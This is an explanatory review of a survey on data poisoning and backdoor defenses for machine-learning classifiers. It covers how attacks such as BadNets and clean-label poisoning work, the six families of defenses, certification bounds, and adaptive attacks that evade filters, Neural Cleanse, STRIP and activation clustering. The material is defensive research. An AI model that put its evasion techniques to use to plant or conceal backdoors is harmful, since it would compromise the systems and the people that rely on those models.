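# Antonio Emanuele Cinà's survey assessment of defenses against data poisoning and backdoors

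## The survey and its six families of defenses

In data poisoning, an attacker manipulates a machine-learning model's training data or training process so that the model fails in a way the attacker wants. The first examples date from 2006, in computer security, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defenses. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2023) reviewed that work and found that researchers had tested most defenses on a narrow set of attacks, and few against an attacker who knew of the defense. Only about one defense in six had been tested on more than one kind of trigger. A trigger is a pattern, such as a sticker on a road sign, that sets off a hidden behavior in a poisoned model.

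Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Kathrin Grosse contributed equally to the survey, which has eight other authors. A preprint came out in May 2022, and *ACM Computing Surveys* published the final version in 2023. Cinà, now an assistant professor at the University of Genoa, included the survey as a chapter in a 2023 doctoral thesis on poisoning, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*. According to the thesis, Cinà modeled the attackers and sorted the attacks, Grosse worked mainly on the defenses, and the two matched defenses to attacks together, so the assessment of defenses is at least as much Grosse's work as Cinà's.

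The survey covers about 45 attacks and more than 70 defenses. Nearly all concern image classifiers, models that assign each picture to one of a fixed set of classes. A short section lists references on spam filtering, speech, text and federated learning (in which many parties jointly train one model). Cinà and his coauthors argue that their scheme carries over to such areas, but they do not apply it to them in detail. They ran no experiments and did not score the families of defenses, so their assessment rests on the tests reported in earlier papers.

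### Three ways to poison a stop-sign classifier

The survey illustrates the attacks with a model that distinguishes stop signs from speed-limit signs. In indiscriminate poisoning, the attacker wants to raise the model's error across ordinary inputs. The poisoned examples shift the boundary between the two classes, and the model begins to classify stop signs as speed-limit signs.

Targeted poisoning is narrower. The attacker manipulates the training data so that the model misreads one particular stop sign, which is itself unaltered, but still classifies almost everything else correctly.

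A backdoor is a hidden behavior that the model learns in training and shows only when the input contains a trigger. In the BadNets attack of 2017, Gu and colleagues put a trigger such as a yellow sticker on some of the training images and changed those images' labels. The trained model read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread stop signs with the sticker as speed limit signs. The attacker has to alter the training data and later put the trigger on a real sign.

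Defenders can usually detect indiscriminate poisoning through ordinary performance measurements, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) points out in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Targeted poisoning and backdoors leave clean accuracy (the share of ordinary, trigger-free inputs that the model classifies correctly) roughly unchanged, so routine tests do not reveal them.

Attackers also differ in how they make the poison, and the survey's evidence is organized around these methods. The crudest is label flipping: leave the pictures alone and mislabel some of them. A bilevel attack is one that optimizes the poison while accounting for how the victim will train on it. For indiscriminate poisoning, Cinà and colleagues write it as one optimization problem nested in another:

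$$\max_{\delta}\; L(V, \theta^\star) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^\star \in \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathcal{L}(D \cup D_p^{\delta},\, \theta)$$

The right-hand side is the victim's normal training, which looks for parameters θ that minimize the loss on the clean data D plus the poisoned examples. On the left-hand side, the attacker chooses alterations δ to those examples that make the trained model perform as badly as possible on clean validation data V. For targeted poisoning and backdoors, the attacker changes the objective to keep the loss on V low while forcing the chosen errors. Solving such a problem directly requires inverting a matrix, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of parameters, so attackers who target large networks have to approximate the solution.

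Feature collision takes less computation than a bilevel attack. The attacker slightly alters a picture of a speed-limit sign until the network's internal representation of it is nearly the same as that of the target stop sign. A person checking the picture still sees a correctly labeled speed-limit sign. Poisoning attacks like this, in which the altered examples keep labels that look correct, are called clean-label attacks. Some bilevel attacks are also clean-label.

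Triggers come in several forms. A patch trigger is a small fixed pattern, like the sticker. A functional trigger spreads over the whole image, for example as a faint wave or a slight warping. A semantic trigger is something that could plausibly be in the scene, such as sunglasses on a face.

### Who trains the model, and what the defender has

What a defender can do depends heavily on who ran the training. The survey distinguishes three learning settings.

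When training from scratch, the victim gathers data, perhaps from the internet or an outside vendor, and trains a model from random starting weights. The victim can use the most defenses in this setting because they hold the data and run the training. But they may lack a set of examples known to be clean, and if all their data came from one untrusted source, they cannot easily use a defense that needs such a set.

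In fine-tuning, the victim downloads a model that someone else trained and trains it further on newly collected data. The victim can filter the new data and alter the new round of training, but can't change the original training, so the downloaded model may already contain a backdoor. One attack, Latent Backdoor, uses a trigger designed to survive when the victim retrains the last layers on clean data.

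Outsourced training, which the survey calls "model training", rules out the most defenses. The victim hands the job to a third party and gets back a finished model. The attacker may be that third party or someone who intercepts the exchange. The victim cannot use robust training, which changes the learning algorithm, because the third party runs the algorithm. The victim could in theory clean the data beforehand, but a dishonest trainer can poison it afterwards. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning*, a shorter 2024 article by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, treats both options as unavailable once the defender has lost control of the data and the training. The victim can still use defenses that start from the finished model, unless the supplier keeps the model too and only answers queries. In that case, the victim cannot repair the model and has to screen the inputs.

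Outsourcing also constrains attackers. The victim will normally test the returned model on data the trainer never saw, and a model with poor accuracy would fail. The usual form of indiscriminate poisoning therefore makes little sense. An attacker could still damage something other than accuracy, as in the "sponge" poisoning that Cinà and others devised, which makes a model slower to answer.

Within these settings, the survey describes each defense by which of four things the defender must have:

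- the training data, possibly poisoned;
- a separate validation set known to be clean;
- control of the training procedure;
- access to the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Access to the parameters has degrees. Some methods have to change them freely, while for others it is enough to fine-tune the model.

### The six families

Cinà and colleagues sort the defenses by what the defender acts on and when.

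| Family | What it does | When it acts | What it usually needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data sanitization | Finds and removes suspicious training examples | Before training | The training data; in a few cases a clean validation set |
| Robust training | Changes the learning algorithm to limit the influence of poisoned examples | During training | The training data, control of training and the parameters |
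| Model inspection | Decides whether a given model is compromised | After training, before deployment | No common requirement; the methods cover all combinations |
| Model sanitization | Removes the backdoor or other poisoning from the model | After training, before deployment | Varies; usually the ability to change the parameters, often some clean data |
| Trigger reconstruction | Recovers the trigger from a backdoored model | After training, before deployment | Varies, but never control of training; often some clean data |
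| Test data sanitization | Detects or cleans inputs that may contain a trigger | While the model is in use | Varies; some methods work when the defender can only query the model |

Only training data sanitization and robust training help against indiscriminate poisoning. The other families look for a hidden flaw in a model that otherwise works, and most of their methods target backdoors specifically.

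Summaries sometimes leave out test data sanitization, which screens a model's inputs. NIST credits Cinà and colleagues' framework as the inspiration for its own classification of poisoning attacks, but does not include input screening among its classes of backdoor mitigation. It lists training data sanitization, trigger reconstruction, model inspection and sanitization, and certified defenses, which prove that a prediction or an error bound holds under any poisoning within a stated limit. The survey does include test data sanitization, which may be the only defense available to a company that rents a model it can only query.

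The families overlap. A reconstructed trigger, for example, can help a defender decide whether a model is compromised, retrain it, or filter its inputs. Where a defense fitted several groups, the authors chose "the most suitable group in terms of writing flow", so ease of exposition played a part. The NIST taxonomy classifies some defenses differently. It lists two methods under training data sanitization that the survey places in separate families. The survey counts Nelson and colleagues' early method, which drops a training example if including it lowers accuracy, as robust training, and Activation Clustering, which groups examples by the responses they produce inside the network, as model inspection. The number of defenses in each family therefore partly reflects how the authors arranged their chapter, and readers should not rely on small differences between the counts.

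### How to read the survey's evidence

Most of the assessment is in two large tables. One records which of the four assets each defense requires, whether it comes with a certificate, and whether it suits deep neural networks. A reader without clean data, for example, can use this table to rule out defenses that need it, but the table doesn't show how well any defense works. It also marks which defenses have a certificate without giving the amount of poisoning the proof covers. The authors note that one entry, by Shan and colleagues, is a forensic tool for tracing poisoned examples after an attack and not strictly a defense.

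The other table matches attacks with defenses. Its twelve rows are ways of poisoning, such as label flipping, clean-label feature collision or a backdoor with a semantic trigger, and its six columns are the families of defenses. Each cell lists the papers that evaluated a defense from that family against that attack. The cells don't show whether the defense stopped the attack almost completely or only weakened it, or how much, if at all, it reduced the model's clean accuracy.

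Cells without papers are marked with a cross or a dash. A cross means that the combination makes no sense, because there is no trigger to reconstruct in targeted or indiscriminate poisoning, and no altered test input to clean in indiscriminate poisoning. A dash means that nobody in the surveyed literature had tried the combination. Of the 72 cells, nine have a cross and 24 have a dash, so more than a third of the combinations that could make sense were untested. Test data sanitization has dashes all along the targeted-poisoning rows, yet the authors think that some of its methods could catch targeted attacks, because such attacks make a model behave implausibly around the target. Some of the gaps exist because the attacks are new. Cinà notes in the thesis that the bilevel attacks, which few defenses have been tested against, are more recent than most of the others and seem harder to detect.

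The survey's wording is sometimes less careful than its grid. The text on training data sanitization describes the attacks with a dash in that column as the only ones not yet "mitigated", which implies that defenders have dealt with the rest. The grid shows only that someone has tested a defense against them.

The survey's table lists thirteen papers for model inspection against patch triggers and one for trigger reconstruction against semantic triggers. These counts are a good guide to where researchers spent their effort, but they do not show that inspection is reliable against patches, since the defenses in all thirteen papers may share a weakness that was never tested. The entries also cannot be added up to get the number of defenses, because the same paper can appear in several rows and columns. AEVA, which works without access to a model's parameters, is listed under both model inspection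 and trigger reconstruction.

The grid also does not separate tests against fixed attacks from tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defense. The authors address this distinction in a third, much smaller table, which has four entries and lists attacks that had broken particular defenses.

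## Filtering training data and training robustly

According to Cinà and colleagues, filtering training data is based on the premise that a poisoned example must differ from the rest of the data to change the model. A defender can therefore look for outliers and delete them before training.

### The sphere and slab filters

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two simple filters for problems with two classes. Both start from the center of each class, meaning the average of its examples. The sphere filter deletes a point that lies too far, in any direction, from the center of the class on its label. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two centers, since that direction matters most for telling the classes apart. For a point x with label y, where μ_y is the center of its class and μ_{−y} the center of the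 other, the filters keep the points that satisfy

$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y \;\;\text{(sphere)},\qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y \;\;\text{(slab)}$$

Suppose the class centers are at (0,0) and (10,0), and someone submits a point at (3,2) labeled as the first class. It is about 3.6 units from (0,0), so it passes a sphere filter of radius 4. But it lies 3 units along the line toward the other class, so a slab filter with a half-width of 2 removes it. (The formula multiplies this displacement by the distance between the centers, so its value is 30 against a limit of 20.) A point at (1,5) passes the slab, which ignores vertical distance here, but fails the sphere. Steinhardt and colleagues used the two filters together.

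The defender must choose the filtering thresholds r and s. Strict thresholds, such as ones that discard 30% of the data, throw away many clean examples even when nobody attacks.

Distances like these reveal little on raw images, because clean pictures of the same thing already differ so much. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, therefore applied the premise to a network's internal features. A trigger by itself strongly predicts the attacker's label, so training tends to amplify it, and the network's responses to poisoned images become different from its responses to clean ones. The defender trains a network on the suspect data and records how a later layer responds to each image in a class. The defender then finds the direction in which these responses vary most, deletes the images furthest out along it, and retrains from scratch.

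Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with triggers such as a single colored pixel. It often removed every poisoned image. After retraining, the network's error rate on triggered images was within about one percentage point of that of a network trained on clean data. The same calculation on raw pixels did not work. The defender also has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images. *Spectral signatures* depend on a gap between clean and poisoned images, and the method's theory requires a larger gap when the poisoned share is smaller. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a clean-label backdoor for which the filter found no poisoned images in most pairs of classes.

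### Attackers who know about the filter

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters against attacks designed with those filters in mind. Besides the sphere and slab filters, they tested one that deletes points with a high training loss, one that deletes points far from their nearest neighbors, and one that deletes points outside the main directions in which the data vary. The attacks targeted a linear support vector machine, which separates two classes with a flat boundary.

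With poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, which the model had to sort into positive and negative. The filters stopped all the older attacks in the comparison, whose designers had not considered defenses. The increases in error show that influential poison does not have to look unusual point by point.

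A defender who had tried only the older attacks would have concluded that the filters worked. The attackers in the new tests had a large advantage because they knew the clean training data, the training procedure and even the test set. Koh and colleagues allowed this because a defense should hold up in the worst case. They studied only automatic filters, and a person reading the emails might still have noticed something odd.

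By the survey's account, nobody had tested a training data filter against three kinds of attack:

- indiscriminate poisoning by clean-label bilevel attacks;
- backdoors with semantic triggers, such as sunglasses;
- backdoors that use bilevel optimization.

In all three, the attacker either optimizes the poison or hides the trigger in something plausible, so the outlier premise looks especially doubtful there.

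### How a defense can be both certified and broken

Cinà and colleagues list the sphere and slab defense as certified in one table and as broken by Koh and colleagues in another. Both entries are correct, because the certificate was an approximate upper bound on the model's average loss and held under conditions that real defenders rarely meet.

The argument behind it is short. Let the attacker add poisoned points equal to a fraction ε of the n clean ones, and let F be the set of points that the filter lets through. Training minimizes the total loss on the clean and poisoned points together, so the trained model's total cannot exceed that of any other model θ. For that other model, the average clean loss plus the worst possible contribution from the poison comes to at most

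$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{clean}}\ell(\theta;x,y)\;+\;\epsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

Every θ therefore gives an upper bound, and Steinhardt and colleagues searched for the lowest one. A stricter filter shrinks F and can lower the bound.

Extending this formula to the error on new inputs requires assuming that the loss on clean training data is close to the loss on test data and that the filter keeps the clean points the model needs. The proof also requires a convex loss, which has no false minima where training could get stuck, so it applies to support vector machines but not to deep networks.

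The strongest results also assumed that the filter used the true class centers, which no real defender knows. Under that assumption, with poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the certified upper bounds on error were 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. The worst attack the researchers found reached only 4% error. Each certificate is calculated for one dataset, and the result can be discouraging. On IMDB reviews, even with the true centers, 3% poison, or about 750 added reviews, raised the error from 12% to 23%.

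When the filter had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both image datasets against up to 5% poison. With 30% poison, the error reached 40% on the digits and 22% on the dogs and fish, because the poison had shifted the filter.

The later attacks on the Enron and IMDB datasets defeated the filters without contradicting the proof. Steinhardt and colleagues offered the calculation as a way to assess a defense at the design stage. It has to run on clean data, so it cannot guarantee the performance of a deployed system. It also bounds only the average loss, so it does not protect the particular inputs that targeted poisoning aims at.

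### Looking for outliers during training

A defender can also search for outliers while the model is learning. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) present one such method, which the survey counts as robust training. They first asked which poisoned images make a targeted attack succeed. Only 8% did in one attack on a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, compared with around 90% in an attack on a network where only the last layer was retrained.

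Deleting the images with the highest loss, or those the model was least confident about, mainly removed clean data because the damaging poison was not among them. Yang and colleagues instead compare gradients, the changes each example would make to the model's parameters, and drop examples whose gradients are isolated from the rest of their class. This greatly reduced the success of several targeted attacks, with a slight loss of accuracy, and ran 6.9 times as fast as the best earlier defense. The premise about outliers therefore holds in a narrower form, since the damaging poison stands out in its gradients, at least for the attacks they tried. They also prove that training on the remaining data proceeds much as it would on the full set, which is a guarantee about the model's performance but does not certify that it resists poisoning.

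### Deep partition aggregation

Other forms of robust training work without looking for poison. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), for example, limits the influence of any one training point. A fixed rule assigns each example to one of k groups, and the defender trains a separate model on each group. A new input gets the class that the most models predict.

The rule that assigns each example to one of the k groups must depend only on the example itself, so that poisoned examples cannot change which groups the clean ones go into. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k. Training must also be exactly repeatable, so that a group the attacker hasn't altered always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each group's data and fix the random seed.

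The certificate follows from counting votes. Adding or deleting one training point changes one group, and so at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 50 models split 36 to 14, the winner still leads by at least 26 to 24 after ten changed votes, but an eleventh could tie the count at 25 to 25.

Ties go to the class with the lower number in the list of classes. If the original winner has the lower number, it survives the tie and the certificate is 11; otherwise it is 10. In general, if class c wins with n_c votes, the prediction cannot change under any combination of up to

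$$\bar\rho=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\ne c}\left(n_{c'}+\mathbb{1}[c'<c]\right)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

additions and deletions. The term 𝟙[c′<c] is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

Altering an image or its label counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because the altered version may land in a different group. A certificate of 10 or 11 therefore covers five such alterations.

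Unlike the 2017 certificate, this one applies to a specific prediction, works with deep networks and needs no assumption about what the poisoned data looks like. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also extends to backdoors, provided that the trigger cannot fool models trained without poisoned data.

The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of additions or deletions at which half of the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

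| Dataset | Models | Training images per model (approx.) | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 780 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
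| Traffic signs | 100 | 390 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

Using more models allows larger certificates, up to k/2 for k models, but only while the individual models are accurate enough to agree. Digits are easy to classify, so models trained on only twenty examples each still do well. On CIFAR-10, nine changes are less than 0.02% of the 50,000 training images, and the vote is right 70% of the time, compared with about 92% for the single networks in Tran and colleagues' experiments.

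Computation is a smaller problem at this scale. Training 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics processor. Training 3,000 MNIST models took over 13 hours, though a defender can train them in parallel. Every prediction also requires running all the models.

The defender can do much better if the attacker can change only labels, because every model can learn general features from the full set of unlabeled images, and only the labels are divided among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version was 89% accurate and certified half of the test images against 392 changed labels.

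Combining models more cleverly may do little to improve on basic partition aggregation. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper limit on how much poisoned data any defense can tolerate. If the conjecture is true, partition aggregation comes within a constant factor of that limit, as long as the individual models learn from as few examples as possible. Further progress would then have to come mostly from models that need less data.

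### Differential privacy and regularization

Differential privacy, originally meant to keep a model from revealing its training records, adds randomness to limit the influence of any single example. In its simplest form, it requires that replacing one record change the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. This also limits the effect of an attacker who controls one record, but with m poisoned records the limit grows to e^{mε}. If ε is 0.1, ten records can change a probability by a factor of up to about 2.7, and a hundred by up to about 22,000. Stronger protection requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. Cinà and colleagues list tests of differential privacy against both indiscriminate poisoning and backdoors, while Yang and colleagues note that one targeted attack has remained effective against it.

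Regularization, which typically penalizes large parameters during training, also reduces the effect of individual points. It comes with no similar guarantee, and Koh and colleagues found that stronger regularization can make a model more vulnerable to indiscriminate poisoning. For backdoors, the survey cites earlier work in which regularization weakened the attack, and a more detailed study by Cinà and others, who found that settings related to regularization affect how well a backdoor works. A defender who tunes these settings only for accuracy may therefore change the model's exposure to backdoors without knowing it.

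### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

The survey does not list certification among the open problems. Researchers have since extended certificates to more kinds of training and attack, but the examples remain small.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify a single model trained in the ordinary way, without an ensemble. At each training step, they compute a region guaranteed to contain every set of parameters that the permitted changes to the data could produce. If all the models in the final region classify an input the same way, no permitted poisoning can change that prediction. But the regions are larger than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is safe.

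Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, remove this slack. They write the attack, the whole training run and the final test as one optimization problem, whose exact solution is the worst damage that any permitted poisoning can do. So far they have done this for models with a single linear layer and datasets of 80 to 320 training points. On one set of 100 points, the solver could prove within an hour that it had found the worst case only when fewer than six labels were changed. With more changes, it still gave a valid limit on the damage, but not an exact one. The result holds only for one random seed and one ordering of the data. On the same small problems, earlier methods based on regions could not certify any accuracy above zero.

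Ensembles still give the larger certified figures. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a small random sample of the data, so that few poisoned images reach any one model, and add random noise to the images to blur small alterations. (Oprea also co-authored the survey.) Their certificates can account for the number of altered images, the size of each alteration, label changes and trigger size. The certificates hold with 99.9% confidence instead of certainty because the ensemble's vote is estimated from a random selection of models.

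On the task of telling 1s from 7s, they certified that more than 45% of test images would be classified correctly under a clean-label backdoor attack on 2% of the training set. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling could certify no images when more than 0.5% of the training set was poisoned. When the attacker could change labels as well as images but used no trigger, some certificates held with up to 3.5% of the training set poisoned.

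These figures apply only to small alterations. In the backdoor test, the squared changes to an image's pixels could add up to at most 1, both in training and in the trigger. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that amounts to turning one black pixel white, so the certificate would not cover a conspicuous sticker. In tests on all ten digits without a trigger, doubling the size of the alterations allowed in the training images removed nearly all the benefit of having a limit. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for the digits and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they list having to train so many as a limitation of the method.

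## Checking and repairing a trained model

A defender who receives a finished model has to check and repair the model itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first defense that does so by reconstructing a backdoor's trigger. The defender needs the model's parameters and a set of correctly labeled clean images, but not the poisoned training data.

### How Neural Cleanse looks for a trigger

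For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that makes the network assign every picture to that class, and flags a class whose change is unusually small. If a sticker makes a network read any road sign as a speed limit sign, a change no bigger than the sticker is enough for the speed-limit class. A class without a backdoor should need a much larger change.

For a possible target class y_t, the search solves

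$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}\ell\big(y_t,\;f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta)\big)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

X is the set of clean images, f is the network and Δ is a pattern of colors. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original color. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to the target class y_t. The second is the sum of the mask's values, so it penalizes large changes. The program adjusts the weight λ as it runs so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered images to y_t.

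The next step is to compare the sizes of the changes. If s_t is the size for class t, its anomaly score is

$$\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. Wang and colleagues flag a class if its score is above 2 and its change is smaller than the median.

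In an invented example, a model has ten classes whose changes have sizes 20, 90, 95, 96, 98, 100, 102, 104, 105 and 110. The median is 99 and the median absolute deviation is 4.5. The smallest value is 79 below the median, so it scores 79 / (1.4826 × 4.5), or about 11.8, and the defender flags that class. The class at 90 scores only 1.3. If its size were 85, it would score 2.1, and the defender would flag it even without a backdoor. A fairly ordinary class can fail the test when the sizes are close together.

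### What it found, and where it failed

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six infected models. Four had a BadNets-style backdoor triggered by a white square covering about 1% of the image. These four classified handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs, and faces from two collections, YouTube Face and PubFig. The other two were face-recognition models that the inventors of the Trojan attack had infected and shared. Their triggers, a square and a watermark, covered 7% of the image.

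All six infected models scored above 3, and clean versions of the same models scored below 2. Neural Cleanse wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,283 people in the YouTube Face model and one of the 2,622 in the Trojan Square model. The search has to run once for each class, which took 5.2 hours for YouTube Face on one graphics processor. Stopping most of the searches early reduced this to 1.3 hours.

In the four BadNets models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the right corner of the image and looked roughly like the original. In the Trojan models, it was much smaller than the original and in a different place. The mask for Trojan Square had a total size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. The two can differ because the search finds the smallest change that activates the backdoor, which may not be the one the attacker chose.

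The same researchers found that on the traffic signs, which were 32 by 32 pixels, the outlier test stopped working once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14. It also became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 classes each had a backdoor, because the infected classes no longer stood out. The search still recovered all of those triggers, so a person looking at them might have noticed the problem. When nine triggers led to the same class, one run found only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

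The standard search also assumes that the trigger works on images from every class. For a backdoor that works only on some classes, Wang and colleagues suggested a separate search for each pair of original and target classes. This worked for one backdoor in a digit classifier, but with 43 classes it requires 1,806 searches instead of 43. They had an idea for a shortcut but left it for future work.

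Neural Cleanse can also fail on the simple patch triggers it was designed for. According to *Pick your Poison* (2023), the search sometimes gets stuck on a poor solution and misses them. It can also find a change that works almost perfectly for a class with no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, one reconstructed "trigger" looked like an airplane, so a network could classify it as "airplane" without having a backdoor. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that methods of this kind look for a fixed pattern in the image, so they fail to detect a backdoor whose trigger is a change of style across the whole picture.

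### Removing a backdoor

A defender can use a reconstructed trigger to repair the model. Unlearning worked best for Wang and colleagues. They took 10% of the training images (all of them for PubFig, which is small), added the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of these, kept the correct labels and trained the model for one more pass. The table shows how often the attacker's original trigger worked before and after unlearning.

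| Model | Classes | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 99.9% | 0.6% | 98.5% | 97.7% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 97.4% | 0.1% | 96.5% | 92.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 97.2% | 6.7% | 97.5% | 97.9% |
| PubFig | 65 | 97.0% | 6.1% | 95.7% | 97.4% |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 99.9% | 3.7% | 70.8% | 79.2% |
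| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 97.6% | 0.0% | 71.4% | 78.8% |

The Trojan models became more accurate because the attack had damaged them. Retraining on clean images without the trigger was much less dependable. It reduced attack success to 11% and 0% on the two Trojan models, but the four BadNets backdoors still worked more than 93% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also tried pruning, or switching off, the neurons whose responses changed most when the reconstructed trigger was present. On the traffic signs, pruning 30% of the neurons in one layer almost eliminated the backdoor and lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. On Trojan Square, the same amount of pruning reduced the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10%, but the attacker's real trigger still worked 87% of the time. A defender would have had only the reconstructed trigger to test the repair with, and so would have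 thought the backdoor was nearly gone.

Fine-pruning is a form of model sanitization that does not need a trigger. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg assume in *Fine-Pruning* (2018) that a backdoor uses neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean images. The defender runs clean images through the network, prunes the least active neurons, and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. The fine-tuning is there because an attacker who expects pruning can train a model to withstand it.

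Fine-pruning eliminated the attack in most cases when the backdoor led to one chosen class, even if the attacker had prepared for pruning. It was less effective against a traffic-sign backdoor that succeeded if the model gave any wrong answer, cutting attack success from 99% to 29%, and from 90% to 37% when the attacker expected pruning. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly lowered the accuracy of their own traffic-sign model.

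Pruning, fine-tuning and unlearning all change the model's parameters, which is why a customer who can only query a model cannot repair it.

### Activation clustering and STRIP

Activation clustering is a form of model inspection that uses the training data. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues describe it in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018). The defender runs the training images through the network and records the last hidden layer's responses. For each class, the defender reduces these responses to 10 to 15 numbers per image and uses a standard algorithm to divide the images into two groups. The algorithm produces two groups even when the class is clean, so the defender needs a further check. One option is to train a new model without one of the groups and use it to classify the images left out. If those images are stop signs with a sticker and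 a false label, the new model should classify them as stop signs. Much like the spectral signatures filter, the method assumes that clean and poisoned images with the same label produce clearly separate responses.

STRIP, which Gao and colleagues published in 2019, is a form of test data sanitization. It needs only some clean images and the model's class probabilities. The defender blends the incoming image with a series of randomly chosen clean images. Blending an ordinary stop sign with other signs should confuse the network and make its predictions uncertain. STRIP assumes that a trigger overrides the rest of the picture, so if the image contains one, the network may keep predicting the attacker's class with confidence. STRIP measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each class. An even split among four classes has an entropy of 2 bits, while a 99% to 1%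 split between two classes has about 0.08 bits. STRIP flags inputs whose blends have unusually low entropy.

### Attackers who know about these defenses

The survey's table of adaptive attacks has three entries for backdoors, and Neural Cleanse is among the broken defenses in each.

Tan and Shokri (2019), in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, tested activation clustering, spectral signatures and the pruning step of Neural Cleanse. All three rely on clean and triggered images producing different activations inside a backdoored network, which they may not do when the attacker controls the training. After activation clustering and retraining, their backdoor still worked on 74% to 96% of triggered images, depending on the network and dataset, compared with at most 2% for an ordinary backdoor. With spectral signatures, it worked on 90% to 97%, compared with less than 2%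 for an ordinary one. Fully removing the backdoor from one CIFAR-10 network by pruning reduced the network's accuracy to 20%, when guessing would score 10%.

Tan and Shokri's evidence against Neural Cleanse is narrower than the survey's table suggests. They assumed that the defender had reconstructed the trigger perfectly, so they did not test whether Neural Cleanse would have detected the backdoor. They tested pruning but not unlearning, which had worked better in the original Neural Cleanse experiments. In two of their four combinations of network and dataset, pruning failed even against an ordinary backdoor.

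In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested detection methods against an attacker who could only contribute training data. Neural Cleanse, activation clustering, STRIP and SentiNet all failed, because they assume that a trigger has the same effect on images from every class. (SentiNet cuts out the part of an image that matters most to the prediction and pastes it onto other images to see whether they change class.) Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 infected traffic-sign models. With its usual threshold, Neural Cleanse flagged the infected class in only 89 of them and also flagged 3,096 clean classes.

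The table shows how often each defense raised a false alarm when Tang and colleagues set it to catch 95% of the infected classes or triggered images.

| Defense | Traffic signs, ordinary backdoor | Traffic signs, adaptive attack | CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoor | CIFAR-10, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 9.4% | 95.3% | 5.4% | 92.5% |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 77.5% | 0% | 21.1% |
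| STRIP | 1.8% | 75.4% | 0% | 21.6% |
| SentiNet | 0.1% | 82.6% | 0% | 85.9% |

Neural Cleanse was no better than chance on the traffic signs, since a detector that flagged 95% of everything at random would have the same 95% false alarm rate. Activation clustering and STRIP remained somewhat useful on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes compared with 43 for the traffic signs. Even a version of STRIP that Tang and colleagues had modified in the defender's favor raised false alarms on 54% of clean traffic signs. They also tried two repair methods on CIFAR-10 models. One reduced the attack's average success rate from 76% to 74%, and the other reduced it from 98% to 92%.

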